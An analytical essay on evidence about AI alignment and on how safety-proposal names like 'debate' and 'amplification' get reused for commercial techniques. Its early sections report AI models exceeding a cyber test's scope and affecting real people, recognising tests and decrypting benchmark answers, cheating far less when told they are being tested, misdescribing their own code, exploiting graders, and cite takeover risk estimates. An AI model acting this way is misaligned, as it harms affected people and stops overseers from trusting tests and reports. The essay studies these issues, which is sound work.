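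The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It deliberately gave the model internet access and ran the tests without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%), affecting real people and organizations.

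The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, and most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. Relying on such a large record is a problem because those transcripts made the average failure rate look tiny, even though the rate in the situation that mattered was around one in five.

Detection was also imperfect. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low" after the first disclosures.

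### Models that recognize a test

Automated audits can put a model in rare and dangerous situations, so they avoid some of the problems of an ordinary usage record. But a model may recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognized a benchmark about finding obscure facts on the web and decrypted the encrypted answers.

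Leike judged that this problem played a minor role in the 2025 trend. Anthropic had found a set of training data that made Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests, and removed it. The final model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. If awareness had been hiding bad behavior, reducing awareness should have revealed more of it. This is good evidence about Opus 4.5, though Leike said he couldn't speak for other companies' models.

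It may not apply to the models of late 2026. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites figures that Anthropic obtained by examining its models' internal activity during audits. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior, so we can't use the 43% to determine how far to correct the audit results, or even in which direction.

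*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect directly in a small experiment. It gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, with or without an opening sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior.

| Model | Cheated without the sentence | Cheated with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

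The older model hardly reacted to the sentence, which fits Leike's view that awareness made little difference to earlier measurements. The newer model cheated about a fifth as often when told about the benchmark. A developer who used only obvious tests would have thought it far more honest than it was. But even without the sentence, it cheated less than the older model, so some of the improvement was real.

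On a wider set of tempting tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next best model. The model misdescribed its own code, claiming to use slightly different numbers from the ones it used. The researcher found this on closer inspection, having first suspected that the grader had wrongly marked some honest solutions as cheating. The model also exploited the grader on a programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. The researcher calls these results very tentative after a couple of days' work, and the comparison in the table comes from one task and one sentence.

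### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano is much less reassured by the record. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), published in September, he wrote that the AI industry wasn't on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He estimated that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These estimates imply about 6% a year in the second and third years, so he expected the danger to grow. He described his estimates as subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model.

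He gave two main reasons. First, AI may soon be able to do all the research that improves AI, perhaps within several months and perhaps not for several years. Second, within six months of that point, algorithms could improve more than they have in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented. He believes the resulting AI would be superintelligent.

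Christiano's other reason is that developers use reinforcement learning to train agents to get as much reward as they can. Such training could lead an agent to seek power, undermine human control and hide what it has done. He had long considered this possible, and he thinks recent incidents show that it is more than a theoretical possibility.

By November Christiano was more worried. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview, he said that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and that there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence arriving in that time if developers didn't slow down. He expected better graders and fixes for reward hacking to keep helping for the next few generations of models, but he thought no single current approach was more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence. He had changed his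 mind partly because of the mathematical results that Constantin mentions, which were evidence of what AI could do rather than of new misbehavior.

Christiano and Leike disagree more about how closely the next models will resemble today's than about today's models themselves. Leike expects the move to automated research to look fairly continuous, which would let developers adjust their safeguards with each new model. If Christiano is right about the speed, the models at the end of those six months could differ more from today's than today's do from those of 2017. Very little of the current record would then count as proven in use. Leike accepts that automated research might leave little time to solve the harder problem.

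Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work, accepted the good record of current models but remained very worried about future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he called most current language models pretty well aligned. He wrote that if he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what an average person would want, he would find it a close call and probably pick Claude.

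*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), which presents its author's intuitions, says that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the rising stakes. A model that misbehaves half as often as its predecessor can still be more dangerous if each failure could do ten times the damage.

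## Reused names and borrowed credibility

Several training techniques share a name with a safety proposal, and critics say this misleads people in two ways. Suppose a company sells a chatbot trained by "debate". If the chatbot does well, people may conclude that Irving and colleagues were right about why debate would keep AI honest. People who know debate as a safety proposal may also conclude that the chatbot is safe.

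Researchers and funders could stop testing a safety argument if they treat the commercial success of a technique that came from it as confirmation. Customers and regulators could make the reverse mistake and trust a product because of the argument, even though nobody has shown the product to be safe.

The chatbot's success supports the argument only if the chatbot would have done worse had the argument been wrong. To check whether the argument supports the chatbot, we have to ask whether the training kept the features the argument relies on, and whether the argument is sound. A faithful copy of the 2018 design that answered only easy questions would have all those features but provide almost no evidence for the argument.

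### Wishful names

In his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about *wishful mnemonics*, the habit of naming part of a program after what its author hopes it will do. A programmer who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could still persuade anyone that it understood something. He thought the General Problem Solver, a famous program from the 1950s, was a rather stupid puzzle solver whose name had caused a lot of needless excitement. He would have called it the Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher.

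Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt made a related complaint in their 2018 paper *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*. Some new terms in machine learning have everyday meanings that suggest things nobody has argued for. Researchers also overload technical terms by using a word with a precise meaning for something else. For example, "deconvolution" meant reversing a mathematical operation called a convolution, until deep learning researchers adopted it for an operation that doesn't reverse one.

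"Debate" has both problems. The 2018 proposal gave the term a precise meaning, but other researchers have since used it differently. In ordinary use, the word already suggests that arguing brings out the truth.

### Debate without a judge

In the 2018 proposal, two AI systems compete before a weaker judge, and the judge's verdict supplies the reward. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, a 2023 paper by Yilun Du and colleagues, uses the word "debate" differently. Its method improves the answers of an already trained model without training it further. Several copies of the model answer a question separately, read each other's answers, and revise their own for a round or two. No copy has to defend a side, no judge picks a winner, and the copies usually end up agreeing. With three copies and two rounds, accuracy on a sample of grade-school math problems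 rose from 77% for a single copy to 85%.

Du and colleagues didn't claim that the older safety argument applied to their method. They cited the 2018 proposal and noted that people judge the debates in it.

Later evaluations were less favorable, partly because several answers are better than one even without discussion. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each of three copies has an independent 70% chance of being right. A majority vote is then right

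$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 \approx 78\%$$

of the time, although the copies never read each other's work. In the 2025 paper *Debate or Vote*, Hyeong Kyu Choi and colleagues separated the two effects on seven benchmarks and found that voting accounted for most of the improvement. They also modeled the discussion mathematically. If $p_t$ is a copy's chance of answering correctly after round $t$, then under their assumptions

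$$\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1} \mid p_t] = p_t$$

so discussion can bring the copies into agreement but doesn't, on average, move them towards the truth. Another 2025 paper, *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, tested five versions of the method on nine benchmarks. They often did no better than simpler ways of using a single model, even when they used more computing.

These results provide very little evidence about debate as a way of overseeing AI. Large gains wouldn't have shown that liars lose to a determined opponent, because the copies weren't opponents. For the same reason, the disappointing results aren't evidence against the 2018 argument. A shared name can lead people to dismiss an idea as well as to trust it. For example, a funder who has heard that "debate doesn't work" might turn down a project like the one in which Kenton and colleagues trained a solver against a critic.

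### Amplification without a person

The name "iterated distillation and amplification" comes from *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarizing Christiano's plan. The hope was that an AI would remain aligned with its user's interests while performing as well as the best systems available. The post added that any parts that weren't learned, such as a search procedure, would also have to preserve alignment.

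*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story about a fictional company called OpenBrain, uses the name "iterated distillation and amplification" for a capability breakthrough. In the story, amplification means using far more computation on a task, by letting a model think longer or by running many copies and keeping the best answers. Distillation means training the next model to reach the same results with less computation. The method helps OpenBrain produce Agent-3, a superhuman programmer. Christiano's plan had a person direct the work in every round, but the models in the story have become good enough to judge even fairly subjective work themselves.

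*AI 2027* doesn't treat iterated distillation and amplification as a source of safety. In the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain develops the method in March 2027. Its safety team starts trying to align Agent-3 in April, but ends up with a model that tries to do what looks good to the company. The scenario does give the older work some credit for capability. It links to the 2018 amplification paper as one of the "minor successes" of self-improvement for general intelligence, although that paper's experiments covered only five toy problems.

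The story also uses "debate" loosely. An older model supervising Agent-3 has Agent-3 do an experiment, wipes Agent-3's memory, and has it repeat the work under a different description. If the results differ, the supervisor reports this to a person. That could be a useful check, but it involves no opposing debaters.

Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) announced a family of open models trained with iterated distillation and amplification, which the company called "a scalable and efficient alignment strategy for general superintelligence". Amplification here meant using extra computation for techniques such as longer reasoning, sampling several answers and verifying them. The company reported that its models beat others of the same size on most standard benchmarks, but it gave no results on whether they were honest or whether people could oversee them.

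Almost four months later, Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) presented the approach mainly as a form of self-improvement and a proof of concept for superintelligence. It also said that building superintelligence would require techniques for reliably supervising AI much smarter than people. Christiano had proposed amplification for that purpose, so the company had adopted the technique's name while still treating the problem it was meant to address as unsolved.

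The press used both descriptions. ETCentric's *Deep Cogito Is Out of Stealth with Hybrid Reasoning Models* quoted the phrase about an alignment strategy, while VentureBeat's *New open source AI company Deep Cogito releases first models* described the method as a feedback loop for capability growth. VentureBeat's description is closer to what the company had measured.

### "Alignment" and helpful assistants

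"Alignment" has kept nearly the same definition, which is getting an AI to do what people intend. The early safety proposals were mainly about doing this when people can't check the AI's work, but companies also use the word for making a chatbot follow ordinary requests. That use fits the definition, so success at ordinary requests can sound like success at the harder problem.

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo traces this change through OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. One of his examples is Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, which set out to train an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo objects that the researchers were inventing a useful product so they would have something to align, rather than improving the alignment of an existing assistant. He finds it absurd that they described this as a way to "tackle alignment directly".

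In a passage Ngo quotes, Anthropic's researchers reasoned that capable general-purpose models had only recently become available, so researchers no longer had an excuse for studying the problem indirectly. The word "laboratory" also suggests a place to study alignment, not a finished solution. But training an assistant to be helpful doesn't test what happens when nobody can judge its help.

Ngo argues more broadly that people took Christiano's accurate predictions and general thoughtfulness as evidence for OpenAI's research directions and overall strategy. Christiano had predicted that AI would advance fairly gradually, and had taken seriously the possibility that existing methods would be enough to build very capable systems. Ngo thinks events have supported both ideas. But other people justified the projects Christiano worked on at OpenAI for very different reasons.

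If people did reason this way, they were mistaken. A correct forecast of how AI will develop is a good reason to trust the forecaster's next forecast, but it isn't much evidence that a particular company should build AI quickly, or that human feedback will lead to a method for supervising superhuman systems. The credibility here is borrowed through a person's name as well as a technique's.

Ngo describes the process as a chain of justifications. Amplification theory was an attempt to solve the hard parts of alignment. RLHF was meant to prepare for such work, and larger language models were meant to give RLHF something better to train. At each step, people came to see the supporting work as typical alignment research, so they could use it to justify work still further from the original problem. Ngo doesn't claim that any individual accepted the whole chain.

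Ngo's example from 2021 is WebGPT, an OpenAI model that could browse the internet and became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. He remembers John Schulman, who was leading the work, presenting it as alignment research, roughly because a model that can look things up should be more honest. A commenter who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team at the time remembered arguing with everyone involved that this was obviously not a good reason.

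Christiano, Irving and Leike justified RLHF as the first step towards better methods of oversight. Ngo concludes that, "to a first approximation, this next thing never came". He says Anthropic instead gave AI systems more and more of the job of checking AI behavior. He knows of only two attempts at more principled oversight research at OpenAI, and says neither made much progress.

OpenAI trained critique models, and by 2026 other researchers had trained models through debate and found some benefits. But there is little sign that commercial training has used a full version of debate or amplification with a person in charge.

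### Replies to the charge

Christiano had warned against this kind of confusion three years earlier in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which says that people should reject "a vague association" between RLHF progress and alignment progress. He wrote that RLHF work doesn't automatically count as alignment research, and that someone has to argue that it addresses an important failure. Work would qualify, for example, if it trained AI to give correct answers where people can't easily judge them and no other feedback is available. In a footnote added later, he complained that people overestimate RLHF's practical effects and misunderstand them "in all kinds of wild directions".

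So Christiano clearly didn't think RLHF's success vindicated the larger plan. Ngo complains that Christiano should have corrected other people sooner. Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's years there, only an endorsement of its safety team, and the 2023 warning came about two months after ChatGPT's launch.

Christiano was more explicit when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, shortly after Ngo's history appeared. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and that people should judge every AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Following this advice would prevent both mistakes. Ngo wasn't reassured, and said in a comment that he interpreted the appointment as a commitment not to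 discuss openly what AI companies are doing.

The most detailed reply to Ngo's history came from Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team. Marks argues that it made scientific sense to study RLHF before anything more complicated. If researchers had gone straight to debate and it had worked, they wouldn't have known whether the contest between the debaters had helped or whether the human ratings alone would have been enough. RLHF provides the comparison needed to tell. This is a strong defense of doing RLHF first, but the comparison is useful only if somebody goes on to test debate.

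Marks also points out that many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, and that progress on deeper problems will probably fix some of the ordinary ones too. So a technique that makes money may still have been alignment research. Marks thinks Christiano's arguments for RLHF mostly look solid in retrospect, and asks critics to weigh the benefits of past work as carefully as its harms.

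Ngo agreed that many things had gone much better than expected, but he attributed most of this to luck, so he was wary of inferring "our strategy is good" from "things are going better than expected". He suggested that researchers avoid the words "safe" and "aligned" and ask which concrete properties of today's systems might carry over to much more capable ones.

A commenter pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the sternest critics of this line of research, had praised an early RLHF paper. Another reader explained that it was the follow-up paper on summarizing text, and that Yudkowsky had liked it because the researchers realized their method would break down under too much optimization and measured how much optimization it could tolerate. Ngo said this moved him a bit towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

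### When a shared name is accurate

A shared name can also reflect a real connection. Christiano and Amodei wrote in OpenAI's announcement of amplification that the technique built on the company's human feedback work by using a system that predicts rewards. Debate and recursive reward modeling also reuse this part of RLHF. By Ngo's own account, ChatGPT used much of WebGPT's code, along with ideas and techniques from InstructGPT.

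Even the reuse of "amplification" has some basis. The post that introduced the full name called the plan notably similar to AlphaGo Zero, and Christiano and colleagues described amplification as closely related to expert iteration, which also improves a model by training it on the results of thinking that uses more computation. *AI 2027* and Deep Cogito both compare their versions to AlphaGo, a resemblance the original plan already had. With the old name, customers can also find the original argument and check it against the product more easily than if the company had invented a brand name.

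Philosophers have argued about how much continuity two theories need to be about the same thing. Laudan's list of successful but mistaken theories included the ether theory of light. In 1982 Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg replied that "ether" might have referred to the electromagnetic field, since the field does what physicists thought the ether did. Laudan answered in 1984 that this standard for reference was much too loose, because two theories can try to explain the same thing without giving the same explanation. Under that standard, we might have to say that Aristotle was talking about curved space-time when he explained why stones fall.

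Psillos later proposed a stricter standard, under which an old term and a new one refer to the same thing only if the new theory keeps the properties that the old theory used in its explanations. He thought "ether" and "electromagnetic field" met this standard, because the field also stores the energy of light and carries it at a finite speed.

Under Hardin and Rosenberg's standard, almost any method that gets better answers out of a model would count as amplification, because it does the same job. Under Psillos's standard, we have to ask which property explains the result, and that depends on which result we want to explain. Repeated training on better answers may be enough to explain why the model becomes more capable, but explaining why it should stay safe requires a person directing the work, and Deep Cogito's description doesn't mention one.

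Even if a technique deserves its name, the safety argument behind it could be wrong. If "ether" did refer to the electromagnetic field, physicists were still wrong to think that light needed a mechanical medium. Similarly, a company could build debate exactly as Irving and colleagues described it and discover that lying is easier than refuting a lie.

### How often people make the mistake

There is good evidence that people reuse the names, but much less evidence that the names change what anyone believes. No survey or experiment seems to have measured whether they do.

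Ngo worked at two of the companies, so his history is useful testimony, but it depends on his memory and his reading of other people's motives. The 2024 post describes optimists who think RLHF has shown that alignment is tractable, but it doesn't show how common that view is. Ouyang and colleagues qualified their claim to have validated alignment techniques. Of these examples, Deep Cogito's announcement comes closest to using a safety proposal's name to lend a product credibility, but it doesn't show that any customer thought the models were safer as a result.

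Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether a method's name affects how much people trust it. They could give two groups of engineers or officials the same description of a training method, call it "iterated distillation and amplification" for one group and "repeated self-training" for the other, and ask how far each group would trust the resulting model with work that nobody can check. A second experiment could tell both groups that the model had sold well and ask whether this made them more confident in Christiano's 2018 argument. The two effects might differ considerably in size. Specialists, for example, might know the method too well to trust the product because of its name, but still put too much confidence in an argument they have heard for years.

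### A renaming test

McDermott's G0034 suggests a way to check a particular case without knowing what anyone believes. We can replace the borrowed name with a plain description of the training, list the safety argument's premises, and ask which of them the description gives us reason to accept.

Deep Cogito's method, for example, might be described plainly as using extra computation to get better answers from a model, training the model to produce such answers directly, and repeating. The table compares the method with the three premises of the amplification argument.

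| Premise in the amplification argument | What Deep Cogito's method has | Does the premise still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The first model can be trusted, because it is weak and learns from a person | Existing Llama and Qwen models that have already learned from a great deal of text | Not for the original reason |
| Amplification preserves trust, because a person directs copies that can be trusted | Longer reasoning, several attempts and answer checking | Unknown; a trustworthy model might remain so when it thinks longer, but no person directs the work |
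| Distillation preserves trust, because the overseer is more capable than the new model | A model with extra computation, which is more capable than the same model without it | Only in part; the difference in capability remains, but the stronger system is the model itself |

Only the difference in capability clearly survives, and by itself it offers little protection. If the original model had bad aims, extra thinking time could make it better at pursuing them, and the next round of training could pass those aims on.

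Deep Cogito presents it as an advantage that the method isn't bound by the overseer's limits. Christiano also wanted to train AI beyond what an unaided person can judge, but with a person still directing the work in every round. Apart from the name, nothing in Deep Cogito's description suggests that anyone directs the work in this way.

The test doesn't show that Deep Cogito's models are dangerous. They could be safe for other reasons, such as being too weak to do much damage. The test also doesn't weaken the company's performance claims, which rest on benchmark scores and would be just as strong under any name.

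The result depends on who writes the description. Deep Cogito says its models can "self-reflect before answering", and using this phrase in the description would make the second premise sound more plausible without adding evidence for it. "Generates more text before answering" would be safer. Better still, someone who doubts the safety argument could write the description and then ask the company whether it is accurate.
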